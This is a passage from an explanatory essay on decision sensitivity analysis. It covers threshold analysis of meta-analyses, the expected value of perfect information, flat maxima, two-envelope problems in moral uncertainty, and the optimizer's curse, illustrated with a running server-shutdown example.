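In one case, Phillippo and colleagues compare six clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, using 14 studies with death as the outcome. The results are log-odds ratios, the logarithm of the ratio between the odds of death under two treatments, so zero means no difference. Treatment 3 came out best. The only study that included treatment 6 found almost no difference between it and treatment 3. A shift of 0.01 in that study's log-odds ratio, or about 1% in the odds, would make treatment 6 the recommended one. Shifts of 0.06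 and 0.14 in two other studies would favour treatment 5. No plausible error in seven of the remaining studies could change the recommendation. Phillippo and colleagues suggest that a panel would probably recommend any of treatments 3, 5 and 6, unless cost or side effects separated them.

Another study in this network compared treatments 1, 3 and 4. It supplied two log-odds ratios, and a flaw in its design could have biased both. If only the comparison of treatment 4 with treatment 1 were biased, its log-odds ratio would have to shift by 5.28 to make treatment 5 the best choice, which means multiplying the odds ratio by nearly 200. But if the log-odds ratio for treatment 3 against treatment 1 also shifts by 0.14, a shift of only 0.02 in the comparison of treatment 4 with treatment 1 is enough to make treatment 5 the best choice.

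The published thresholds imply that the 0.14 shift accounts for nearly all of treatment 3's fall to the level of treatment 5. The 0.02 shift matters because it keeps treatment 4 from overtaking them both. A shift of 0.12 in the first comparison alone, or of 0.11 in the second in the opposite direction, is enough to make treatment 4 best. A one-way analysis of this study would therefore have found that the recommendation was fragile, but it would have missed how close treatment 5 was, because the second comparison on its own made that treatment look very far behind.

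One-way analysis missed the reversal in the server case, and such misses become more likely as the number of inputs grows. If ten inputs on the same scale have equal influence and all err in the unfavourable direction, the decision reverses when each is wrong by only a tenth of the error that one-way analysis would require. Errors can also cancel, so it helps to know their likely directions. For a bias shared by a group of comparisons, Phillippo and colleagues add the comparisons' influences, keeping their signs. For several unrelated biases, they suggest reporting the nearest point on each rival's boundary, which is found by the minimum-distance calculation with Euclidean distance.

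Their larger case covers 41 interventions for social anxiety, with 100 studies that directly compare 84 pairs of them. The best intervention was group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the antidepressant phenelzine. The smallest threshold was 0.46 standard deviations of the outcome, beyond which individual cognitive therapy would become the choice. A shift of that size would remove about half of the estimated difference in that comparison. Only five thresholds were below 0.8, a conventional mark for a large effect, and none lay inside its 95% credible interval. A bias shared by all the drug treatments would have to reach 0.67 to change the choice. The panel could therefore review only those five comparisons in detail instead of all 84.

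These results make the recommendation look fairly secure against bias, though they don't rule bias out. A large trial can have a narrow confidence interval and still be badly biased, so the width of the interval doesn't show how wrong the estimate is. Someone who knows the field still has to judge whether a bias of 0.46 is believable.

### Poor evidence and fragile advice

Panels already grade the quality of their evidence. In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) checked whether low grades mark the places where a recommendation could reverse. They used a slower method, adding bias to one comparison at a time, in steps, and rerunning the analysis until the recommendation changed.

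In a network of weight-loss programmes, low-fat diets ranked first, with an average weight loss after a year 7.9 kg greater than with no diet, and low-carbohydrate diets were close behind. In six of the ten comparisons, a bias of 5 kg in either direction would not have changed the recommendation. In three others, a bias of about 1 kg was enough to put low-carbohydrate diets first. In a second network, on osteoporosis drugs, Caldwell and colleagues judged that plausible bias in six of 16 comparisons could change the recommendation, though they called their limit on plausible bias conservative. Neither network showed an apparent relation between the quality grades and how easily bias could change the recommendation.

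A grade reflects how far a result might be wrong, but the threshold in the formula depends on the gap between treatments and the study's influence. Weak evidence about a treatment far behind the leader therefore matters little, while a slight flaw in a good trial can matter if the choice between the top two treatments depends on that trial.

The tenth weight-loss comparison would have needed a correction of 4.5 kg to change the advice. With that correction, the model fitted the other evidence badly: its misfit score was 20.4, where about 10 would indicate a good fit. The reversal was therefore less plausible than the size of the correction alone would suggest, because the correction conflicted with other trials.

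The robustness of a recommendation can also depend on the outcome considered. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* (Wells, Bujkiewicz and Hubbard, 2022) applied Phillippo's method to accident prevention in homes with young children. A package of education, low-cost equipment, help with fitting it and a home inspection ranked first both for getting stair gates installed and for getting household products stored safely, but the recommendation was robust only for stair gates.

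### When one decision leads to another

Many problems involve a series of choices, with new information arriving between them. Analysts often draw these problems as influence diagrams, graphs of the decisions, uncertain events and values, with arrows showing what affects what and what the decision-maker will know at each point. They then compare whole strategies rather than single choices, such as "buy a weather report, and take the umbrella if it forecasts rain".

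*Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2008) shows that the one-way calculation still works in decision circuits. When one probability varies, the expected utility of each strategy follows a straight line. The change needed for another strategy to match the current best is therefore the gap between their expected utilities divided by the difference in their slopes. In the paper's example, the probability of sunshine is 0.6, and the best strategy is to buy the weather report and follow it. That strategy remains best for any probability between 0.44 and 0.84. Outside that range, the weather is predictable enough that the report isn't worth its price.

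There can be too many strategies to list. An agent that sees ten yes-or-no signals before choosing between two actions can face 1,024 combinations of signals, so it has 2 to the power of 1,024 strategies. Bhattacharjya and Shachter avoid listing them by working through the decision points one at a time, which yields bounds for every input at once. For the probability of sunshine, their algorithm guarantees that the strategy stays best from 0.44 to 0.67 and that it is no longer best below 0.44 or above 0.89. The algorithm can't determine whether the strategy is best between 0.67 and 0.89, because that depends on what the walker would do without a report, a situation that never arises under her current strategy. A binary search, which solves the problem again at selected values, then finds the exact upper limit of 0.84. Bhattacharjya and Shachter recommend using the quick bounds to identify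 the critical inputs and the search to examine them.

In such problems, the distance is harder to calculate for joint changes. Probabilities at successive steps multiply one another, so the boundary between two strategies is usually curved, as it was for the server when the probability and the benefit changed together.

### Reversals the calculation cannot find

A distance to reversal covers only the listed actions and states. Suppose the assistant could also lock the account behind the suspicious login, which would be worth 70 if there was an intruder and −2 if there wasn't. The expected gain is 0.22 × 70 − 0.78 × 2 = 13.8, compared with 2 for the shutdown. Locking the account is the best of the three actions for any probability of intrusion between about 0.03 and 0.64. If it were left off the list, a threshold analysis would lead the company to investigate whether the probability is above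 0.20, which doesn't matter if the assistant can lock the account.

Varying the numbers won't reveal a missing state either. If the intruder may also be inside the backup server, shutting down the first server might achieve very little, but the table doesn't include that possibility. Bhattacharjya and Shachter therefore treat changes in a model's structure, such as learning a fact before the first decision instead of after it, separately from changes in its parameters. Even within a given structure, a method may hold a quantity fixed for convenience. Phillippo and colleagues assume that the amount of variation between trials stays the same when they adjust for bias, and they advise repeating the analysis with other values for it.

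Methods that extrapolate from slopes can also miss a jump. Under the contract with the flat downtime penalty, small changes in the expected duration did not affect the gain just below the limit, so the duration's influence was zero and the formula would give an infinite distance to the reversal. An analyst has to list such cut-offs and check each one separately.

A reversal caused by wording has no distance to compute, because none of the inputs change. The company can find such a reversal only by asking the manager to make the same choice described in different words.

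## Does a reversal near the threshold matter?

The choice to shut down the server reverses if the true probability of intrusion is below 0.20, which is 0.02 less than the estimate of 0.22. The company can't tell from this how much it would lose by choosing wrongly. There is a good argument that the loss must be small, because the two actions are equally good at the threshold where their ranking changes.

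### Why errors near a tie are cheap

A short proof makes the argument exact. Suppose an analyst's estimate of each action's expected utility is within e of the true value. She picks A, which has the highest estimate, but B is really the best. Then

true value of A ≥ estimate of A − e ≥ estimate of B − e ≥ true value of B − 2e.

The first and last steps hold because each estimate is off by at most e, and the middle step holds because A had the highest estimate. So A is at most 2e worse than the best action, however many actions there are. The loss reaches 2e only if the two estimates tie, A is worse than its estimate by e, and B is better than its estimate by e. If A's estimate was higher than B's, the loss is at most 2e minus the difference.

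For the server, suppose p is off by at most 0.04. The estimated gain from shutting down is then off by at most 4. This 4 replaces 2e because leaving the server running counts as 0, with no error. The estimated lead is 2, so a wrong choice is worse than the right one by at most 4 − 2 = 2.

Kassirer and Pauker called such a decision a "toss-up" in a 1981 article of that name. Richardson and Detsky, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, suggest that doctors treat a gain of a few days of life expectancy as a toss-up and a gain of two months or more as important. In their example, warfarin, which prevents blood clots, gives 55-year-olds with a form of heart failure an average of 115 extra quality-adjusted days, assuming that taking it doesn't lower their quality of life. The recommendation reverses for patients who value a year on warfarin at less than 0.92 of a year without it.

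If the gain falls in a straight line, a patient who takes warfarin loses about 14 days for each 0.01 below that threshold. The loss is two weeks for a patient who values life on warfarin at 0.91 and nearly six months for one who values it at 0.80.

### Flat maxima

An error can matter even less when it affects a rule applied to many cases. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, consider a person who repeatedly judges which of two objects is brighter, earning one cent when right and nothing when wrong. She should pick the first object whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be brighter. If her probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, this rule earns her an average of 0.75 cents per trial. Using any other cutoff between 25% and 75% would reduce her earnings by at most about 8%.

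In the server example, suppose the assistant sees many logins, with probabilities of intrusion spread evenly from 0 to 1, and shuts the server down above 0.30 instead of 0.20. It makes a mistake only on the tenth of logins that fall between the two cutoffs, and each mistake loses 5 on average. The loss is 0.5 per login, compared with an average gain of 32 under the correct rule. With a cutoff of 0.25, the assistant makes half as many mistakes and each loses half as much, so the loss falls to 0.125 per login. Because the loss grows with the square of the error in the cutoff, the average gain is nearly flat around its maximum.

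Von Winterfeldt and Edwards conclude that eliciting exactly the right probabilities and payoffs is unimportant. *Flat Earth Economics* (2006) reaches a similar conclusion about production planning, where even large departures from the optimum often make little difference, so information for fine-tuning a decision is often worth little. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) treats this insensitivity as an advantage because it lets people choose a simpler model with little loss.

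The 8% figure makes the loss look a little too small, however. Someone who ignored the objects and flipped a coin would still earn 0.5 cents per trial, so looking at the objects adds at most 0.25 cents. A cutoff of 25% loses 0.0625 cents, which is a quarter of that gain.

The flat-maximum argument also applies only when the choice is continuous, such as where to set a cutoff, or when there are many closely spaced actions. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards note that it means little when there are about as few actions as states. On a single night the company has two actions and two states, and the loss from wrongly shutting down is proportional to how far p is below the threshold.

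### A close estimate is not always a close call

The toss-up argument is sound when the true probability is near the threshold, but the company knows only that its estimate is near the threshold. We can compare two versions of the server example in which p has the same average but a different spread.

| | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of p, equally likely | 0.18 or 0.26 | 0.05 or 0.39 |
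| Average p | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gain from shutting down at each value | −2 or 6 | −15 or 19 |
| Average gain from shutting down | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that leaving the server running is better | 50% | 50% |
| Average gain if the company learns p first | 3 | 9.5 |
| Value of learning p | 1 | 7.5 |

The two versions have the same estimate, margin, distance to reversal and chance of a reversal, but a mistaken shutdown loses 2 in the narrow version and 15 in the wide one. The 2e bound holds in both, though it is not very reassuring in the wide version, where the estimated gain can be off by 17.

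The last row is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI), meaning how much better one would do on average by learning an uncertain input exactly before choosing:

EVPI = average utility when choosing after learning the input − expected utility of the best choice now.

In the wide version, the company would shut the server down if it learned that p was 0.39 and leave it running if it learned that p was 0.05. Its average gain would be 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 0 = 9.5, which is 7.5 more than it expects now.

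Information has value only if it changes the decision, as Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, point out. In their example, a policy to reduce traffic pollution is worth adopting if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year, and the estimate is below that. Learning that the true number is 450 would gain nothing. Learning that it is 700 would gain 200, the amount by which the policy exceeds the minimum. EVPI can therefore also be written as

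EVPI = chance that learning the input changes the decision × average loss avoided when it does.

For the server, this is 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the narrow version and 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 in the wide one.

Learning p means learning how often logins like tonight's turn out to be break-ins. Learning whether there is an intruder tonight would be worth more, because the company would then shut down only if there was one. It would gain 0.22 × 80 = 17.6 on average, which is 15.6 more than it expects now. The 15.6 is the same in both versions because it depends only on the average p.

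### The formula for a normal distribution

If the current best action's advantage over its only rival is uncertain and follows a normal distribution with mean m above 0 and standard deviation s, then

EVPI = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With perfect information, the decision-maker gets the advantage when it is positive and zero when it is negative. On average she gets m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s). Without the information she expects m, and subtracting this gives the formula. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) traces the integral behind the formula to Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

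For the server, m is 2, and s is 100 times the standard error of p.

| Standard error of p | Chance that shutting down is wrong | Average loss when it is wrong | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16% | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.04 | 31% | 2.56 | 0.79 |
| 0.08 | 40% | 5.71 | 2.29 |

When the standard error doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, the chance of a mistake rises by less than a third, but the expected value of perfect information nearly triples. An analyst who reported only the chance of a mistake would miss most of the change.

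For a given s, EVPI is highest at an exact tie, where it is about 0.4s. With a standard error of 0.08, EVPI is 3.2 at a tie but only 0.7 if the expected gain is 8. So the toss-up argument and the worry about reversals are both partly right. At a tie, the company loses nothing by flipping a coin instead of rereading the same evidence, but better evidence would also help most there.

Lee and colleagues extend the formula to three options and test it on a trial of inhaler treatments for chronic lung disease. The formula gave an EVPI of $1,019 per patient and repeated resampling of the trial data gave $976, a difference within the random error of the resampling. They warn that the formula can mislead when the distribution isn't normal. For the two-value distributions above, it would give 0.79 and 5.8 instead of 1 and 7.5.

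### A throat-cancer decision

Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, argue that a decision should count as sensitive to an input only if the input's EVPI exceeds an amount the decision-maker cares about. They recalculated a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected benefit of 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had varied inputs one or two at a time and concluded that the choice was sensitive to five of them: surgical deaths, disease-free survival after surgery, how much adding radiation improved that survival, and quality of life after each treatment.

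Felli and Hazen gave most of the uncertain inputs a distribution that peaked at the original estimate, with 95% of the probability inside the input's plausible range, and simulated the decision. Learning every uncertain input exactly would be worth 6.07 weeks, or 5.6% of the 108 weeks. Learning any one of the five flagged inputs would be worth less than 1.2%, or about nine days. The most valuable single input to learn was disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original authors had not flagged.

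That last result may not be the fault of threshold analysis. As Felli and Hazen describe the original study, it never varied survival after radiation, and no method can flag an input that was not varied. The finding about the five flagged inputs is better evidence against the older method. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, had already compared several measures on three published problems and found that measures based only on how likely a decision is to change can greatly overstate sensitivity, because the change in payoff is often small.

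EVPI is also in the same units as the outcomes, so it is easier to judge than a distance. Six weeks falls between the few days Richardson and Detsky call a toss-up and the two months they call important. Felli and Hazen thought the total was probably significant but left the final judgement to the decision-maker.

EVPI for single inputs can miss a joint effect, just as one-way threshold analysis can. If p is equally likely to be 0.205 or 0.235, and the cost of a needless shutdown is independently equally likely to be 18 or 22, each input has an EVPI of zero. Learning both would reveal the combination that reverses the decision (0.205 and 22) a quarter of the time and avoid a loss of 1.1, so the pair has an EVPI of about 0.27. In the cancer analysis, the two most valuable pairs that Felli and Hazen mention were worth 3.3% and 3.0% of the 108 weeks.

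Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, describe the choice among three Swiss sites for a nuclear-waste repository. Geologists estimated the chance that erosion would expose the waste at each site within a million years. An uncertain factor may strongly affect that chance without changing which site is best, while a factor with a smaller effect may be more likely to change the choice. Further study should concentrate on the factors more likely to change the choice.

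EVPI is an upper limit on what any real investigation can be worth, since no study removes all doubt. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses this limit as a stopping rule: researchers can end a trial if even perfect information would not justify continuing to the next analysis. (Whether an assistant should ask a question before acting depends on a similar comparison.)

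### When small losses stop being small

Multiplying every value in the server table by a thousand would not change the threshold or the distance to reversal, but it would raise the EVPI in the wide version from 7.5 to 7,500. A percentage loss would not show this increase. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards concede that a 1% loss on a billion-dollar decision is still $10 million.

Repetition has a similar effect. If the assistant uses 0.22 for a thousand similar logins whose true probability is 0.18, its expected loss is 2,000. The losses can't cancel out, because choosing the worse action never produces an expected gain. But the company could correct all thousand decisions by learning p once, so in the narrow version it should be willing to spend up to 1,000 to do so. If each login had its own unrelated error, the company would have to investigate the logins one by one, and each investigation would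 be worth 1.

Jackson and colleagues likewise multiply the value per person by the number of people the decision will affect, now and in future, though that number is uncertain. In the inhaler trial, the recommended treatment was best in 80% of the resamples. An EVPI of about $1,000 per patient comes to about $10 million for 10,000 patients.

Repeated small losses are worse still if the decision-maker can go bankrupt. Wendt (1973), in *Some Criticisms of the General Models Used in Decision Making Experiments*, warns that maximising expected value can ruin anyone who cannot afford a large loss, and reprints a textbook table of gamblers' chances of ruin. Someone who starts with 90 units and bets one unit at a time at even odds, until she has either 100 or nothing, has a 10% chance of ruin if her chance of winning each bet is 0.5. If her chance of winning is 0.45, she loses only a tenth of a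 unit per bet on average, but her chance of ruin is 87%. Betting and not betting have the same expected value at 0.5, so mistaking 0.45 for 0.5 is an error of 0.05 at a decision threshold.

The utilities should already reflect how bad bankruptcy is, but a table of gains and losses for a single bet doesn't show how much that bet adds to the risk of ruin. Similarly, a table that compares acting now with never acting leaves out the value of information that an irreversible action makes useless. If the assistant wiped the server instead of shutting it down, the company couldn't use anything it learned about p an hour later. In the wide version, perfect information would have been worth 7.5 before the wipe and nothing afterwards.

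When payoffs jump, a small error in an input can cause a large error in expected utility. In the contract example, more than eight hours of downtime incurs a penalty of 30. If the shutdown has a 5% chance of exceeding that limit, the expected gain falls from 2 to 0.5, so the assistant should still shut the server down. Learning the duration beforehand would avoid a loss of 28 in 5% of cases, which gives an EVPI of 1.4. EVPI therefore accounts for the jump that slope-based methods miss, provided that the analyst has put the penalty in the model.

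Even a correct EVPI is an average. A value of 1 could come from an even chance of losing 2 or from a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000, and a company that could not survive losing 1,000 would want to know which. Sainfort and Jalal (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Decision Models*, think existing methods all handle close calls badly. One of their proposals is to plot the probability that the best option wins by at least a given amount, for a range of amounts. Extending the plot to negative amounts would distinguish the two cases.

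### Who supplies the distribution?

The narrow and wide versions differ only in how p is distributed, so the company can't tell from a single estimate and a threshold which one it faces. It also has to elicit the spread, which experts often get wrong. If the elicited spread is too narrow, the calculated EVPI will usually be too low. An analyst who took the standard error of p to be 0.04 when it was 0.08 would put the value of learning p at 0.8 instead of 2.3.

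A plausible range can be useful even without a distribution. The company's range for p was 0.12 to 0.33. If the average is 0.22, EVPI is zero when p is certain to be 0.22, and highest when p has a 52% chance of being 0.12 and a 48% chance of being 0.33. Shutting down when p is 0.12 loses 8, so EVPI is at most about 4.2. If finding out more about p would cost 5, the company can skip it without settling on a distribution, but if it would cost 2, the choice depends on the distribution.

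Disagreements about values are harder to fit into this framework. One manager puts the cost of an outage at 10 and the other at 30. With equal odds on each, the gain from shutting down is either 9.8 or −5.8, and EVPI is 0.5 × 5.8 = 2.9. This is the value of learning which manager is right, assuming one of them is, but if they simply care about different things, there is no right answer to learn.

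## Can averaging over the uncertainty settle the choice?

If more evidence would cost more than it is worth, the company has to choose with the estimates it has. The general Bayesian procedure is to put a probability distribution on every uncertain input, average each action's utility over those distributions, and choose the action with the highest average. On this view, uncertainty about a probability or a value is the same kind of uncertainty as uncertainty about the weather. A threshold inside the plausible range may be a reason to investigate, but it doesn't justify rejecting the action with the highest average.

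### When the average of p is enough

For a single decision about the server, only the average of p matters, because the gain from shutting down, 100p − 20, is linear in p. The three analysts' estimates of 0.16, 0.21 and 0.29 average 0.22, so the gain is 2, the same as if all three had said 0.22. The spread of their estimates affects how much the company should pay to learn p, but not what it should do if it must act now.

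This shortcut fails if the payoff isn't linear in p. Suppose the company loses a customer only if two separate logins with the same unknown p are both break-ins. The chance of that is p², which averages 0.05 if p is equally likely to be 0.18 or 0.26, but 0.077 if p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.39.

It also fails if the probability and the values are correlated. Write b for the benefit of a justified shutdown and c for the cost of a needless one. The gain is (b + c)p − c, and its average is

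(mean b + mean c) × mean p − mean c + covariance of (b + c) with p.

Suppose a high p indicates a crude mass attack, which does less damage than a targeted one. The benefit is then 100 if p is 0.05 and 60 if p is 0.39. The gain is −14 in the first case and 11.2 in the second, which averages −1.4, so the assistant should leave the server running. The average p is still 0.22 and the average benefit is still 80, so an analyst who elicited the two inputs from different people and multiplied the averages would get the wrong answer.

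### Half as much or twice as much

Averaging over values requires a unit, and the choice of unit can change which option is recommended. Suppose B is equally likely to be worth half as much as A or twice as much. In units of A, B is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 on average, so B looks better. But A is also equally likely to be worth twice as much as B or half as much, so in units of B, A is worth 1.25 on average and looks better.

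The same arithmetic appears in the two-envelope paradox. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and whichever you pick, the other seems to be worth 1.25 times as much. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, traces the arguments for switching to one of three errors: a formal mistake such as equivocation, neglect of uncertainty about the unit of measurement, or an invalid decision rule. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, switching gains $10 when you hold the $10 and loses $10 when you hold the $20, so on average it gains nothing. The figure of 1.25 comes from the second error, because it uses the amount you hold as the unit and treats that amount as the same in both cases.

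*Multiplier arguments are often flawed* warns people who compare charities this way that the bias towards switching grows with the uncertainty. If B is equally likely to be worth ten times A or a tenth of A, averaging the ratios makes each look about five times as good as the other.

The same problem arises with the company's two managers, who put the cost of an outage at 10 and 30. If the benefit of 80 is the fixed unit, the cost averages 20 and the threshold is 0.20. If the cost of an outage is the fixed unit, the benefit is either 8 or 2.67 times as large, which averages 5.33, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 5.33), or about 0.16. An analyst who estimated p at 0.18 would reach opposite decisions under the two calculations. If both managers were guessing how much money customers would claim back, money is the right unit and the threshold is 0.20. If the managers care about different things,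 it's unclear what to hold fixed.

Brian Tomasik's essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* describes a choice between sparing one human from pain and sparing two elephants. An old estimate that Tomasik uses gives an elephant about a quarter as many neurons as a human. If every animal counts equally, helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human. If moral weight is proportional to neurons, helping the elephants is half as good. With equal odds on the two views, each option is on average 1.25 times as good as the other.

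Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved if the uncertainty is factual. Suppose we have settled that what matters is a measurable kind of pleasure, and we can create either one happy human or two happy elephants. The human would have 1 unit of pleasure, and the elephants are equally likely to have 0.5 or 2 between them. The elephants average 1.25, so we should create them. Starting the calculation from the elephants no longer favours the human, because switching to the human would gain 0.5 or lose 1, an average loss of 0.25.

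Tomasik thinks there is no solution if the uncertainty is about what matters. Multiplying every value in the neuron-based view by 1,000 doesn't change which option is better under that view, but it raises the human's average to 500.5 and the elephants' only to 251. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which a faction for each view bargains over resources.

*The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* defends the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which had published averages of this kind for farmed species. The organisation's project assumed that only pleasure and pain matter, so most of its uncertainty was factual, about how well brain size or behaviour indicates what an animal feels. It also fixed the human value at 1 in every calculation. The justification is that people know directly how much a pricked finger hurts, whatever turns out to be true about neurons.

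Readers of the post objected that an alien could fix its own value at 1 and conclude that humans matter more. One reader imagined a person with amnesia who doesn't yet know what human or alien experience is like. She is indifferent between helping a human and helping an alien, so she would accept a penny to help the human. Once she has experiences again, she will use them as her unit of value and pay two pennies to help the alien instead. She can therefore foresee losing a penny. The author replied that this would require strange priors. If human and alien experience can each be worth only N or N/2, and she learns that human experience is worth N, the alien's can't be worth twice as much.

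That reply is sound, but it means fixing the human value at 1 isn't a complete answer. The recommendation depends on a joint distribution for both values, which, as the same reader pointed out, nobody seems to have written down and updated.

When moral theories disagree about what matters, another approach is to rescale them. The philosophers Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively favour giving each theory's values the same variance across options, so that theories we find equally credible have equal influence. Rescaling separately for each decision is practical, but it can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also ignores the stakes, so with only two options the more credible theory always determines the choice. The elephants and the human would tie, and so would the two managers, because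 the gains of 9.8 and −5.8 implied by their costs would be rescaled to equal and opposite amounts.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to rescale across every option a person might face, though they admit that hardly anyone would know where a particular option falls in that distribution. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator on this work writes that it failed in a certain sense. He adds that any efficient method that doesn't let one theory dictate the outcome will be sensitive to irrelevant options and open to manipulation by lying.

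*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) instead proposes asking how much the decision-maker wants each option, supposing a given moral theory is true. The answers share a scale because they are all one person's desires. But how the stakes under one theory compare with those under another must then be elicited too, and is probably as hard to state as the cost of an outage.

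This seems worth accepting, since the company can test such a rate like any other input. If the two managers' views count equally, the average gain from a shutdown is positive as long as one point on the sales manager's scale is worth less than 9.8/5.8, or about 1.7, points on the security manager's. Their colleagues may be able to agree that it's worth less than that, even if they can't agree on an exact rate.

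### The optimizer's curse

Even when every option has a value in the same unit, picking the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Suppose every option is truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one isn't:

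| Number of options | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The effect is weaker if the options differ in true value. With three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is too high by 0.54 standard errors on average. At two standard errors apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original paper gave the overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05.

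An overestimate need not lead to a bad choice, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate overestimation from bad choices for companies that test several treatments and deploy the winner. Suppose the true values of two treatments are 10 and 8, and the estimates are 9 and 11. The company deploys the second treatment and overestimates its value by 3. The company's regret is 2, the difference between the best treatment's true value and that of the one it deployed. Regret depends only on which treatment the company picks. In their simulations, choosing by uncorrected averages worked best for minimising regret, while corrected estimates were often better for predicting how well the winner would do.

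But the overestimate does affect the choice if one alternative has a known value. The best of ten worthless security tools will look worth about 1.5, so a company that could get it for 1 would buy it and waste its money.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior distribution before ranking the options. Suppose the true values θ follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t, and each estimate y is normally distributed around its θ with standard error s. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of θ given y is proportional to the product of the two bell curves. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

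−(θ − m)²/(2t²) − (y − θ)²/(2s²).

This is another normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak, where the slope is zero and (y − θ)/s² = (θ − m)/t². Solving for θ gives

adjusted value = m + b(y − m), with b = t²/(t² + s²).

The factor b is the fraction of an estimate's distance from the prior mean m that remains after shrinkage. If all the options are equally good, t is 0, so b is 0 and every estimate shrinks to m. If the estimates are very precise, b is close to 1 and they barely change.

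If the standard errors are equal, all the estimates shrink by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same, but unequal errors can reverse it. Suppose the company is comparing two security tools, and the true benefits of such tools average 0 with a standard deviation of 4.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated benefit | 8 | 10 |
| Standard error | 2 | 6 |
| b | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Adjusted benefit | 6.4 | 3.1 |

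Tool B has the higher estimate, but more of that estimate is probably luck. A reader of Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box held 50 coins and was labeled accurately. The other nine held 45 coins each, but their labels were off by the difference between two random numbers of up to 20, and one of them read 60. Anyone who chose by label alone would have taken that box and ended up with 45 coins instead of 50.

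Shrinkage can reverse the server decision too. Suppose that for suspicious logins of this kind, p averages 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the estimate of 0.22 has a standard error of 0.04. Then b is one half and the adjusted probability is 0.19, so the assistant should leave the server running. But if the analysts had already allowed for the lower average when they arrived at 0.22, shrinking their estimate would count that information twice. The company should find out how they reached the figure before adjusting it.

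Organisations that run many experiments can estimate m and t from their own results. *SAGE* (2026) does this for a series of changes to an AI agent's prompts that appeared to improve results by 29.4% in total. The measurement noise was larger than the estimated spread of the true effects, so the correction was substantial. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) adds a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to limit the damage from a wrong prior. This method had less bias than existing ones in simulations and on real data, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

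### What if the distribution is wrong?

A company with few past cases has to elicit the prior, and the choice of tool then depends on what it elicits. Tool A stays ahead of tool B only if the standard deviation of true benefits is below about 11. Another reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the adjusted estimates are just new estimates, which may have the same problem.

Robust Bayesian analysis addresses this by varying the prior. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines it as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". The analyst elicits only the features of the prior that people can judge, then considers a class of distributions with those features. If the same action is best under all of them, the choice among them doesn't affect the decision. If not, the analyst can elicit another feature, chosen to narrow the class most usefully.

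The shape of a distribution can matter even when an expert has been specific. Suppose she says that an unknown quantity has a median of 0 and is equally likely to be inside or outside the range from −1 to 1. A normal distribution and a Cauchy distribution both fit this, but the Cauchy gives extreme values much more probability. Suppose we then take a measurement with a standard error of 1.

| Measurement | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
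|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 4.5 | 3.09 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 6.87 | 9.80 |

If an action is worthwhile only when the quantity exceeds 3.5, a measurement of 4.5 leads to opposite decisions under a normal prior and a Cauchy prior. The normal prior shrinks all measurements by the same proportion, including surprising ones, while the Cauchy prior barely shrinks a surprising measurement. Few experts could say which prior has the shape of their own beliefs.

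The server decision is easier, because only the average of p matters. If the company knows only that p lies between 0.12 and 0.33, the gain from shutting down could be anything from −8 to 13. But if the analysts can agree that the average lies between 0.21 and 0.24, the gain is between 1 and 4, even if they disagree about the rest of the distribution.

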